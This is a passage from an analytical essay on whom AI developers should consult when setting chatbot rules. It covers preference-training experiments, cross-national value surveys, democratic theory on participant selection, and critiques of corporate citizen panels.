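For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the whole unweighted pool and another on PRISM's own representative US sample. They repeated the experiment with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, starting from the same untuned Llama model at each size. Training made preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

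The test used the 75 principles from Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the American public. For each principle, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions, and every model answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers to each question five times by how well they followed the principle, with the answers shown in a different random order each time. The table gives the results for the largest models. A first place earns four points and a last place none, so the average is two.

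| Training data | People | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Whole pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (untuned model) | – | – | 1.49 |

The panel's model beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0%. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and the advantage of weighting grew from 0.04 points in the smallest models to 0.08 in the largest.

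Sana and colleagues conclude that demographic representativeness improves a model's fit with the public's values. The weighted model's small gain is consistent with this, but the panel's much larger gain is hard to attribute to demographics. Both methods aim at the same demographic balance on average, so their results should have been closer if balance were the main cause.

Repetition is one possible explanation for the panel model's advantage. Every model received the same number of training steps, so the models went through the whole pool's data about twice, the US sample's 12 times and the panel's 20 times. The models with more passes did better. The researchers retrained the panel and US-sample models for fewer steps, so that all the models had changed by similar amounts, and the ranking stayed the same with slightly smaller gaps. But the panel's model still went through its data about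 12 times. The researchers also drew only one panel, which may have happened to include unusually careful raters. Training on several random groups of 145, without quotas, would show how much of the advantage comes from balance.

Even the gain from weighting may not come entirely from balancing the demographics. The unweighted model counted every comparison equally, so people who supplied more comparisons had more influence. The weighted model also removed that extra influence.

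The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of nationality. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, because the researchers matched the panel to American demographics but didn't require members to be American. Yet the panel's model followed the American principles better than the model trained on the US sample. Americans' preferences may not be very distinctive, or repetition and chance may have hidden a real difference.

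No member of the public judged the finished models. GPT-5.2's rankings were fairly consistent, and six methods of combining them produced the same order. The scoring is therefore robust to the choice of method, but all the rankings came from one AI judge, so the choice could still matter when combining rankings from people who disagree.

Sana and colleagues warn that matching a population's demographics is only part of making a process democratically legitimate, because a balanced panel can still miss important views that its demographic categories don't capture.

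### Five countries, the same questions

Researchers were comparing countries' views on machine ethics before chatbots became popular. In 2016, researchers at MIT launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors from around the world chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Most visitors wanted to save more lives, but countries differed in how strongly they favoured, for example, the young over the old. Visitors chose to take part, so they weren't a representative sample of any country. The site also covered only extreme dilemmas, while most questions people ask chatbots are much more ordinary.

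*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) improved on both points. The survey firm YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for a funny wedding toast or help talking to one's mother, and picked the best of four answers to each. Professional translators prepared the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions.

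For most requests, three of the four answers were chosen to differ on one of two dimensions that explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. One answer leaned toward each end of the chosen dimension, and a third was balanced. The fourth was what Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote by default.

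People within each country disagreed widely on both dimensions, but the five countries' distributions were similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were everyday and non-political. The survey questions behind the dimensions are about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride, which have little to do with requests for travel recommendations.

However, the countries did differ in how often people chose the default answer:

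| Country | Default answer chosen |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

The main analysis excludes these choices because the default answer usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, so including it would have given those values two of the four answers. This is a reasonable way to measure values, but the countries look similar only after removing 61% of Americans' choices and 35% of Indians'. The 26-point gap could reflect values, translation or a preference for a particular style of answer. Whatever the cause, a company that asked only Americans would have overestimated how much Indians liked its model's default answers.

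The result also depends on how organisers combine the countries. People chose the default 49% of the time if the five countries count equally, but about 41% if the countries are weighted by population, because India has most of the people.

### Why a share of variation can mislead

*PLURAL*, the project that turns worldwide survey answers into training data, found a much sharper contrast between countries. It trained a simple program to guess people's country from their survey answers, using 100 people each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The program was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

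This shows that national patterns of values differ, but not that the countries would vote differently. Suppose that, for each of 50 unrelated statements, 80% of people in one country and 60% in another agree. A program that counted how many statements someone agreed with could identify their country about 94% of the time, even though a majority in both countries would agree with every statement.

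A small share of variation can make differences between countries seem less important than they are. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six western European countries about using chatbots for emotional support. Among those who used them this way, country accounted for 4.2% of the variation in perceived benefits that remained after adjusting for demographics, 5.0% in use and attitudes to it, and 6.1% in trust.

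Two countries can make opposite decisions even when nationality explains little of the variation in people's answers. Suppose country explains 5% of the variation in how much people trust a chatbot, and each country adopts a rule if most of its people trust the chatbot more than the overall average. If trust is normally distributed, the rule would have about 59% support in a country one standard deviation above the average country and 41% in a country one standard deviation below it, so only the first would adopt it.

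Amat-Lefort and colleagues infer from the low percentages that demographics are the main source of variation. They found that social status, age, religion and marital status predicted people's views. But the variation that country doesn't explain also includes differences between people who share these characteristics, which could easily be larger than the demographic differences. To predict whether a new sample would change a decision, an organiser needs to know each group's level of support and how close the vote is.

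### Principles, cases and the answers on offer

The choice of questions can hide or expose disagreement between samples. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Ratings of whether a model should reflect people's values averaged 54 and varied widely. Any reasonable sample would probably endorse accuracy, which may help explain why the Americans in Anthropic's experiment agreed so much about principles.

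The priorities people stated were only weakly related to how they later judged actual replies. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task or the particular conversations may partly explain this. Participants may also have given little thought to their priorities. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reanalyses the instructions that PRISM's participants wrote for an ideal model. These averaged only 40 words, and the paper treats them as "top of mind" preferences, which recent news may have influenced.

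When people choose between answers, differences between samples can show up only if the answers differ in ways people care about. Zhang and colleagues gave the same everyday requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all of the models gave answers that favoured secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of the human participants' preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, usually none was traditional, and often none emphasised security. A sample of devout villagers and a sample of secular city-dwellers might then choose the same answer because the options didn't include one the villagers liked.

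To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%. The researchers then fine-tuned models towards each set of values, using an AI judge to pick the preferred answers. The models fine-tuned on the more varied sets beat the originals about 70 to 90% of the time, while those fine-tuned on ordinary sets did so only slightly more often than chance.

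The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare people who saw the same answers. This is difficult in PRISM because participants wrote their own prompts.

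Results depend on the choice of prompts as well as the choice of answers. If OpenAI had chosen more prompts about honesty for its 2025 study, the 80% agreement with the Model Spec would probably have been higher, and more prompts about sexual content would probably have lowered it.

### Affected people and everyone else

There is much less evidence on whether affected people would choose different rules from the general public. Google DeepMind's STELA project drew up rules with marginalised communities but did not give the same task to a cross-section of Americans. A good way to test this would be to ask both groups about the same concrete cases. For example, researchers could show blind people and a random sample of sighted people the same chatbot descriptions of photographs of strangers, and ask which ones the chatbot should have refused to give.

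*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a survey design that comes closer. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how much they expect AI to affect them personally in a given area, and say whether they expect the effect to be good or bad. They then choose between pairs of regulatory proposals whose features vary at random, such as whether the aim is safety or innovation and whether the rules are national or international. Researchers can then compare the choices of people who expect to be affected with those of people who don't. But people may not know that an algorithm has rejected their job application, and someone who expects AI to affect medicine may have no particular stake in a given rule about it.

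*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) compares two other groups, prominent figures in AI and members of the US public. The public voted on pairs drawn from 20 fears and 20 hopes that the prominent figures had expressed. The researchers could match younger figures in AI with younger members of the public, which helps to separate the effect of working in AI from the effect of age. But because all the options came from the prominent figures, members of the public could not vote for a fear that only they had.

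Users and non-users differ more clearly. In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, an average of 29% of participants had used a chatbot for emotional support, ranging from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 59% in the UK. Users were more often aged 25 to 44, highly educated and of higher social status. A company that asked only users how a chatbot should respond to a lonely person would leave out most of the public, including many who are widowed or have less education. It is unclear whether those people would want different rules, because the researchers asked only users for detailed opinions.

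Recruiting groups in different ways can also create a false difference between them. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed about 1,800 people each in the United States and Germany on how important qualities such as safety and accuracy were when they chose AI services. It used a different survey company in each country. If one company's members were more used to technology, the results could show a disagreement between the countries that didn't exist. This problem would be worse in a study of affected people, since researchers might find blind participants through a charity and everyone else through an online panel.

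### Where the sample probably matters

The choice of sample is unlikely to change a rule that large majorities support everywhere, such as a rule against making up facts. It is most likely to change the result when support is close to the threshold and the groups disagree. This probably applies most to religion, sex, family and politics, since countries' general values differ on these subjects and OpenAI's participants disagreed with its rules most often on political and sexual content. But no result described here compares representative national samples on how a chatbot should handle these subjects. The five-country survey used mostly everyday requests, and PRISM covered controversial topics but its participants were English-speaking volunteers.

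The most useful experiment not yet done would repeat Anthropic's 2023 process with a new sample of Americans and with samples from two or three other countries, such as India and Brazil, keeping the seed statements, moderation and scoring the same. Differences between the new American constitution and the 2023 one would show how much the results vary by chance. If the Indian or Brazilian constitution differed from both by much more than that, the choice of public would probably be the reason.

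## Should the sample change with the decision?

Two extreme cases suggest that no single public suits every decision about AI. If a county of 500,000 people sought advice on its benefits software from a random sample of 1,000 people worldwide, there would be about a 6% chance that the sample included even one resident. The county's residents would be an equally odd choice to decide whether a company should release a model that can break into computers on every continent.

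### Why one public may not be enough

In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, Fung (2006) assumes that the main reason to involve the public is that the people authorised to decide, usually politicians or officials, are deficient in some way. They may lack knowledge, public spirit or the respect they need for others to comply. Whom to involve then depends on which deficiency the organisers want to correct.

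Fung describes five ways of selecting participants. Most public meetings are open to anyone and tend to attract wealthier and better-educated people and those with strong opinions. Organisers can also recruit from groups that seldom come. They can choose people at random, which Fung considers the best guarantee that participants will resemble the public. Or they can rely on *lay stakeholders*, unpaid people with a deep interest in the subject, such as parents on a school council, or on *professional stakeholders*, who are often paid to represent an organisation.

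He then matches these methods to three purposes. If officials have lost touch with public opinion, a random or deliberately varied group that discusses the issue can restore legitimacy, and its conclusions can be purely advisory.

Fung thinks participants need real authority if the existing arrangement is unjust, because officials typically ignore advice that threatens the people who benefit from that arrangement. His example is Porto Alegre, Brazil, which in 1989 began moving decisions about its capital budget from the city council to open assemblies. People with lower incomes were more likely to take part, because the assemblies dealt with problems such as sewers and housing. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75% to 98%.

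If officials can't solve a problem alone, they may need a few committed residents. Starting in 1994, Chicago's police held open meetings in each of 280 neighbourhood beats. A small core of residents did much of the work and learned how the courts and city services operated. Fung warns that such a small group may not serve justice, which often requires many people with varied perspectives. He concludes that no single design can achieve all three purposes at once.

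Fung drew these conclusions from programmes that had worked. These successes show that a design can serve a purpose, but not how often it does or whether another design would have done better. They also come from government, where it is usually clear who is authorised to decide.

The political theorist Mark Warren reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a democratic system has to do. He argues that it must give affected people the power to be included, help them form a collective view, and be able to act on that view. Voting treats people equally and produces a clear result, but it doesn't show why they voted as they did. Discussion can bring out those reasons but may never settle the issue. Warren therefore recommends combining such practices, and thinks the best combination depends on the setting.

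*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that developers train each AI system to meet standards that suit its social role and that the relevant stakeholders have agreed on. Developers might then ask pupils, parents and teachers about an AI tutor, but they would need to ask a different group about a tool that drafts contracts. The proposal is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which may act as a tutor, a translator and a confidant. The paper suggests that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good general assistant, which would require consulting a much broader public.

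### Six questions about a decision

These arguments suggest six questions that organisers can ask before they recruit anyone.

| Question | What the answer helps to settle |
|---|---|
| How far do the effects reach? | The target population |
| Does a public authority already have jurisdiction? | The target population, and who can enforce the result |
| Must one rule bind everyone? | Whether different groups can decide separately |
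| How unequal are the stakes? | Which groups need guaranteed places |
| Who has the relevant knowledge? | Who should testify or draft the rule |
| Can the choice be reversed? | How much time and money to spend on asking |

A setting that affects only the user, such as the length of answers, doesn't require consulting a wider public. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes making an AI system serve its operator's goals from making it serve society's, which also requires attention to its effects on other people. The paper notes that an AI system can harm others because its operator violates existing norms or because those norms don't cover a new capability. Consultation is most useful in the second case, since an operator who breaks an accepted norm mainly needs to be stopped.

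*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) offers a practical way to check who has jurisdiction. Organisers choose a type of AI system and collect every instrument that governs it. They record whether each is binding and whether it gives an agency a duty or an affected person a right. For a new AI data centre, the list would include zoning rules, utility agreements, disclosure requirements and any advisory council. If an authority is already responsible, the residents of its jurisdiction are the natural population to start with. The list also shows what participants can't change, such as an individual's legal right to appeal.

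What people know is a reason to hear from them, but not necessarily to give them a vote. Fung cites the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches. If that is the only reason to involve the wearers, Fung says, they need only complain to policymakers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI developers. It describes the number of layers in a model as too technical for community governance, but suggests that communities could help decide what safety tests should cover and what standard a model must meet before release.

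Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compares AI tools to means of transport, which range from bicycles to rockets. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang says that development of safe tools such as translation should keep accelerating, and warns of irreversible damage. The comparison is also useful for deciding whom to consult, though Tang was not discussing that question. A company can try a new default for translation, ask users about it and change it a week later. An irreversible decision justifies a larger sample, more deliberation and perhaps a higher threshold for approval.

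Organisers should ask separately whether they can reverse the rule and whether they can reverse its effects. A company can change how its chatbot responds to a suicidal person within hours, but it can't bring back someone who died because the old response was bad.

### Matching five decisions to a public

The table applies the six questions to five very different decisions.

| Decision | Population | Selection | Role of stakeholders |
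|---|---|---|---|
| A worldwide chatbot's default on political topics | Adults everywhere for a shared minimum, and each country's adults for local details | Separate national samples, balanced by political opinion | Parties, journalists and election officials testify |
| Its response to a user in suicidal crisis | People who have been suicidal and those close to them | Private screening questions in a large random sample, plus recruitment through clinics | Clinicians draft responses and can block unsafe ones |
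| One county's benefits system | County residents | A lottery among residents and another among applicants | Applicants help to set the rules on errors and appeals, and caseworkers testify |
| A US procurement standard | US residents, including non-citizens | A national lottery with quotas | Agencies and vendors testify, and affected communities review particular uses |
| Training or releasing a model with dangerous cyber capabilities | Everyone in the world | A standing global assembly chosen by lottery | Specialists estimate the risk, and likely targets testify |

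### A chatbot's politics

A chatbot's default on political topics affects users worldwide, but elections and political parties are mostly national. A German panel can judge better than a global one whether a description of a German party is fair. The company also needs some rules that apply everywhere, such as a ban on secretly favouring a candidate. A global sample could set these rules, and national samples could add to them.

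A simple majority within a country is a risky basis for such rules. Suppose 55% of voters support the governing party and 45% the opposition, and a proposed rule makes the chatbot describe the government's record generously. If 90% of government supporters and 20% of opposition supporters approve, the rule has 58.5% support overall. Requiring a majority in each political camp would block it. For decisions like this, quotas on opinion matter more than quotas on income.

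Parties and campaign groups know a lot about political bias, but they also want to win, so they should give evidence but not be members. The worst conflict is between local jurisdiction and the interests of minorities. Where a repressive government could dictate the national default, the global minimum should take priority, although the government may then ban the product.

### A user in crisis

The stakes are more unequal here than in the other four cases. Most people will never need this response, while for a few it could affect whether they survive. A cross-section of the public can say what it wants the chatbot to achieve, such as recognising the indirect signs of suicidal intent that came up in OpenAI's study. But most of the people in it won't know which wording makes a desperate person leave the chat.

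People who have been suicidal are more likely to know, but recruiting through clinics and charities would miss those who have told nobody. Organisers could find some of them by including a private, optional question in a large random survey. If one respondent in 20 reported having been suicidal, a survey of 4,000 would identify about 200 people, and organisers could invite them to take part with proper support. They should not ask anyone who is in crisis to help write policy.

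*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that a user's request at that moment can't settle the matter, because a good assistant respects the person's underlying values, which can take priority. Experienced crisis workers have standards for respecting those values, so they are well placed to draft the responses.

Clinicians and former patients may still disagree, especially about privacy. Someone whose last crisis ended with police at the door may never want a chatbot to alert anybody, while a clinician may think an alert is sometimes necessary. Evidence can show how often alerts prevent deaths and how often the prospect of one stops people from confiding. Balancing those outcomes is a value judgment, and former patients have a strong claim to a large say in it. The answer may also need to vary by country, because attempting suicide is still a crime in some places, where an alert could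 lead to an arrest.

### A county's benefits system

The county is the easiest case for choosing a population, because a local government already has jurisdiction and the effects mostly stay within its borders. The county also has a list of applicants, so with privacy safeguards it could invite a random sample of them, including people it turned down. The list would not include people who never applied because they found the process too difficult, so the county would have to look for them through food banks and schools.

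In practice, organisers may hear from the staff instead of the people affected. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of participatory AI projects, found 24 papers that involved people who use an AI system's decisions but only 14 that involved people subject to them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a study in which municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations mapped how a city's algorithmic system worked. The researchers chose the ombudsmen and organisations because they help protect citizens from administrative harm. These groups probably know more about recurring errors than any single claimant, but ombudsmen mostly hear from people who know how to complain.

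If a tenth of residents receive benefits, a random panel of 40 would include about four recipients, and the other 36 might care more about fraud than about wrongful refusals. But taxpayers have a claim too, and giving claimants control of everything would let them decide how much their neighbours pay. The county could instead divide the decisions. Elected officials, perhaps advised by a panel of residents, would decide eligibility and spending. A panel of applicants would decide how the software explains refusals, how quickly a person reviews a mistake, and which errors are serious enough to suspend the system. This follows Fung's view that excluded people need authority and not only a chance to advise.

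### A US procurement standard

The US government is clearly the authority behind a standard for the AI it buys, so the population sampled should be everyone subject to its decisions, including non-citizens. An open call for comments would mostly attract vendors and organised groups, so a lottery with quotas is a better way to choose who judges. A panel matched to the subject, as Frazier and Reddie propose, could supplement the national panel where a particular community has much more at stake, as in immigration cases.

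The difficult question is how to use the vendors' knowledge. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, observes that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI. These experts often have a direct interest in how governments regulate it. A vendor's claim that a requirement is impossible to meet may be true, or the requirement may only be expensive for that vendor. Organisers can reduce the problem by having competing vendors and independent engineers answer the same questions in front of the panel.

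As with Frazier's council, the American standard would affect people outside US jurisdiction if companies adopted it for all their customers. The federal government could limit this by writing the standard only for the models it uses and not rewarding companies that apply it elsewhere.

### A model with dangerous cyber capabilities

A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software could harm people in countries whose governments have no influence over its developer. Tang describes the worry that an AI asked to solve a hard cybersecurity problem carelessly damages other websites and services. Because the effects reach so far, the population sampled has to be global. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of national governments and the companies building the most advanced models.

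Members of such an assembly could not judge from a demonstration whether a model is dangerous. They could decide how much danger is acceptable. Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth *B*, and a serious attack made possible by the release would do harm worth *H*. If *p* is the probability of such an attack, release is worthwhile on average only if

*p* × *H* < *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/*H*

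Specialists can estimate *p*, while the comparison between *B* and *H* depends largely on values. If the assembly considered a serious attack 200 times as bad as the benefits were good, it would accept a probability of up to 0.5%. The assembly would also have to decide what to do when specialists disagree. If their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 2%, a cautious assembly would refuse the release, although the lowest estimate would permit it.

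Training and release are separate decisions. Training such a model can already be dangerous if the developer fails to contain it, but the developer can stop. A company that offers a model through its own servers can also withdraw access. But once it publishes the model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, it can't get them back. The assembly should set a stricter limit for publishing weights than for a monitored trial.

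Reach and jurisdiction conflict most sharply in this case, because everyone is at risk but no global authority can stop a developer. For now, a national government would have to enforce the assembly's limit, and it might refuse if it wanted the capability for its own military. Care also conflicts with speed, because an assembly needs months to prepare, and hospitals may need the same model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. A standing assembly could set the limits in advance, so that specialists would only have to apply them when a new model appeared.

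### Different groups in sequence

Most of these cases need more than one group, and organisers have to decide what each group does and in which order. A common suggestion is that affected people set the agenda, stakeholders and experts testify, and a representative body judges. For the rule on describing photographs, blind users might put family pictures on the agenda. Engineers and a charity for victims of domestic violence would then give evidence, and a random sample of the public would weigh usefulness against privacy.

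The sequence draws on affected people's knowledge but leaves the final decision to people with no special interest in it. In a conversation published by Taiwan's digital ministry, Tang similarly says that global deliberation needs three methods at once, at several levels. One is assemblies of randomly selected people, which Tang values partly because they save time. Tang also claims that random groups of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to reach the same conclusion. That is plausible for a simple poll but much less certain for deliberation, since Spada and Peixoto knew of nobody who had run several identical assemblies and compared their conclusions.

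In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Tang by saying that polls give only broad indications of how the public may judge different proposals. Taiwan has tried two ways of learning more. Pressian's *조롱만 하는 SNS?* describes how the vTaiwan project took up the dispute between Uber and the taxi industry in 2015. More than 900 people spent about a month voting on statements in Polis, the software that Anthropic later used. Their points of agreement became the agenda for a broadcast meeting of Uber, taxi representatives and three ministries. Uber promised to encourage its drivers to get commercial licences, and the transport ministry promised to change the rules.

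The public set this agenda and stakeholders negotiated over it, but no representative body judged the result. Polis participants had also chosen to take part. The agreement didn't end the conflict. In 2016 Taiwan changed its law to increase fines for Uber drivers, and Uber left for a time before returning in partnership with car rental firms. A better-chosen sample might not have prevented this, because the companies' financial interests would have been the same.

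A 2024 assembly on fraudulent online advertisements, many of them deepfakes, used a representative sample. According to transcripts in SayIt, a public archive of speeches and interviews, the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what Taiwan should do, then chose 447 people to match the population. They deliberated at tables of ten, where each person had to convince the nine others before an idea went further. The assembly had no separate stage for fraud victims, but many people have seen such advertisements, so the stakes were less unequal than in the suicide case.

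When an interviewer asked whether some groups had been hard to bring in, Tang answered "Not at all", citing Taiwan's low political polarisation and cheap rural broadband (SayIt, 2025). Cheap broadband removes one obstacle to taking part, but it doesn't show that people who ignored the message would have agreed with those who replied.

Affected people can lose influence between the stages, because a representative body may dismiss every problem they put on the agenda. Organisers can require that body to answer each problem in writing, and can let a few people from the first stage point out misunderstandings in the draft decision before the vote. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) describes a design that avoids separate stages by having affected people, system developers and policymakers deliberate together. Affected people identify themselves in response to an open invitation and can't work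 for the developer. Policymakers make the final decision, so the design works best where they already have jurisdiction and the public trusts them.

The usual order doesn't suit every decision. For the cyber model, the representative body should go first, because specialists can't apply a limit until it has set one. For the response to a suicidal user, the public might set the broad aim, but former patients and clinicians should settle the details. The group whose judgement matters most to the remaining question should make the final decision.

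### Choosing the sample to get the answer

Matching the sample to the decision gives a lot of power to whoever does the matching. In the earlier example, 78% of the general public but only 20% of blind people support a rule that stops a chatbot from describing people in photographs. A company could survey whichever group agreed with it and still sound principled, by calling the rule a privacy question if it asked the public or an accessibility question if it asked blind people.

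Having more defensible publics makes this easier. Suppose a company can justify asking any of five publics, and each has an even chance of agreeing with it. If their opinions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 97%

Real publics often agree with one another, so the true chance is lower. But a company that commissions private polls first doesn't need to rely on chance. It can find out which public agrees with it and then argue that this public was the right one to ask.

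Current practice suggests that the people who decide whom to involve often have an interest in the answer. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveyed people working on AI systems about who determines the scope of stakeholder involvement. 44% named the development team among the main deciders, 35% named senior executives and 35% named the company's lawyers. Only 4% said they involved the general public, although 28% acknowledged that their system affected it. The outside group they involved most often was typical end-users, usually to test a prototype or its usability. This doesn't prove that anyone rigged a consultation, since a team with a deadline may turn to users simply because they are easy to reach. But a convenient sample can favour a company unintentionally, because customers who still use a product are likely to be fairly content with it.

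It is better to keep matching samples to decisions, with restrictions on how the matching is done, than to ask the same public every time. Using one public could avoid the problem, but someone would still have to choose that public, and it would suit many decisions badly, as the county example showed.

A company could restrict itself by publishing, in advance, its rule for matching samples to decisions. Medical researchers face a similar temptation to report whichever result looks best, so they register what they will measure before a trial begins. The company could announce, for example, that it will reserve places for any group that a proposed rule could seriously harm, and that it will ask a global sample about any default that applies worldwide. Because the matching rule would cover many future decisions, writing it to get a preferred result in one dispute might hurt the company's position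 in the next.

The company would still have to interpret a published rule, for example by deciding what counts as serious harm, or whether a default on sexual content is a matter of safety or of local custom. It could also predict some disputes and write the rule to suit itself. Worked examples would reduce this freedom, as would a promise to publish every poll the company commissions on the question, including polls of groups whose answers it decided not to use. If Americans, users and a global sample all gave the same answer, readers would know that the choice of sample had made little difference, and if they disagreed, the company would have to defend its choice openly.

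The alternative is to let an independent standing body choose the sample. It could handle cases that no rule anticipated, and it would have no product to protect. But someone must appoint and fund it, and if its members came mainly from the industry, it would have the same bias as the officials described in *Lost in Translation*. Public trust in it is also uncertain. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI guardrails, while *Lost in Translation* cites polling in which people preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it. The results may differ because the questions did, but neither shows that people would accept a particular group of experts.

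The boundary problem also arises here, since a vote on who should appoint the body would require deciding who can vote. It is less serious at this stage because the appointers would not know most of the decisions to come, so they would find it hard to pick members who favoured one side in all of them. Fixed terms and choosing some members by lottery would make this even harder.

The two replies work better together. A published rule gives outsiders something to check the body's choices against, and the body can settle disputes about what the rule means. Setting up a trusted body could take years, but a company can publish a rule before its next consultation, along with when it chose the sample and why it rejected other samples.

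## Can any sample make a company's decision legitimate?

A company could publish its rule for choosing samples, follow it, and still ignore everything the respondents said. Some critics therefore think that the debate about whom to ask misses the question of who holds power. They doubt that any group a company recruits can give that company a right to decide, so their objection to Anthropic asking American adults would also apply if it had asked Indians or nurses.

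### Nobody outside the panel chose it

Cristina Lafont (2017), a political philosopher, argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory* that giving mini-publics the power to make political decisions would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. The members of a mini-public hear evidence, argue and perhaps change their minds, while everyone else knows as little as before. If its decisions were binding, nonmembers would have to obey them without having heard the arguments behind them, and some would disagree with them. Lafont calls this "blind deference". Nonmembers also can't vote the members out.

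A panel member's resemblance to other citizens is a weak basis for authority. A retired teacher in Ohio might share her age, income and politics with a member and still object to how that member votes. Yet people often defend panels on the grounds that the members are ordinary citizens and so represent people like themselves. Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* harshly compares this idea with the populist belief that a leader can embody the people.

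Supporters of mini-publics have a better reply, which is that the panel is meant to differ from everyone else. Few people have time to study how a chatbot should respond to someone in crisis, and a panel can show what they might think if they did. That is a good reason to take the panel's verdict seriously, but it doesn't oblige anyone to obey it.

Lafont accepts mini-publics but wants other uses for them. Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024) quotes a passage from her book saying that a panel's disagreement with the general public could give minorities "a powerful tool to challenge consolidated majorities". If most of the public supported the invented rule against describing people in photographs but an informed panel rejected it, blind users could cite the panel in a campaign to change other people's minds.

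Her objection applies only partly to companies. She is writing about political systems in which citizens already have a vote, but the public did not elect the Anthropic employees who wrote Claude's constitution. A panel that took over some of their decisions would not displace elected representatives. The objection becomes much stronger if a company cites its panel as a reason for legislators not to regulate it, because the panel would then be competing with elected officials.

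### Who sets the question

The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a related argument about AI companies in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. He draws on Hanna Pitkin's account of descriptive representation. An assembly that only resembles the public provides information about what the public thinks, which a company can use or ignore. The public has not authorised the assembly to act, and the assembly does not have to answer to the public afterwards. If people dislike what a panel on chatbots concluded, its members will probably have dispersed before anyone can complain to them.

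Farrell's main example is OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic input, which led to its ten grants. OpenAI suggested questions such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures and how it should present disputed views. Farrell says AI companies regard these questions as a nuisance, and that the call avoided matters central to their profits, such as who decides when to release a new model and who gets the money. OpenAI also said it did not intend the experiments to be binding, "at least for now".

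*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024), by the legal scholars Cohen and Suzor, describes a similar pattern across the industry. It cites interviews in which people who work on AI said that commercial labs tend to seek quick input on narrow questions and seldom involve the public in deciding which problems to work on. Companies also keep the right to judge which recommendations are feasible. After its 2025 study, for example, OpenAI decided for itself which of the participants' requests to adopt, defer or decline, and the participants had no way to appeal.

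Farrell has met many idealists in the field and doesn't dismiss this as hypocrisy. He suggests that engineers like mini-publics because a small group standing in for a population resembles the simplified models they build. But good intentions offer only limited protection, because the next chief executive may not share them.

How serious this problem is depends on what the company claims. Its control over the agenda is a limitation that readers can take into account if it says only that it asked 1,000 people and considered their answers. But a claim that the public decided is false, however carefully the company chose the sample.

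### Groups that outlast a panel

Farrell and his co-author Hahrie Han think real democracy consists of organised groups struggling over power and resources, and that its great achievement is to keep the struggle peaceful. On this view, a polite discussion among strangers leaves out most of what makes democracy work. A panel of 1,000 people who never meet again can't return next year with more members and a lawyer, as a union can after losing an argument with a company.

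Cohen and Suzor argue that outsiders first need to be able to organise if they are to challenge a company's decisions about AI. Workers on food delivery apps and on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where some AI developers found people to rate chatbot answers, have contested the algorithms that manage them by demonstrating, writing letters and campaigning to embarrass brands. Formal appeal procedures mostly handle individual complaints, so these workers had to find their own ways to act together. Cohen and Suzor would like groups to have official ways to contest decisions, such as data cooperatives that negotiate with AI developers over the use of their members' data.

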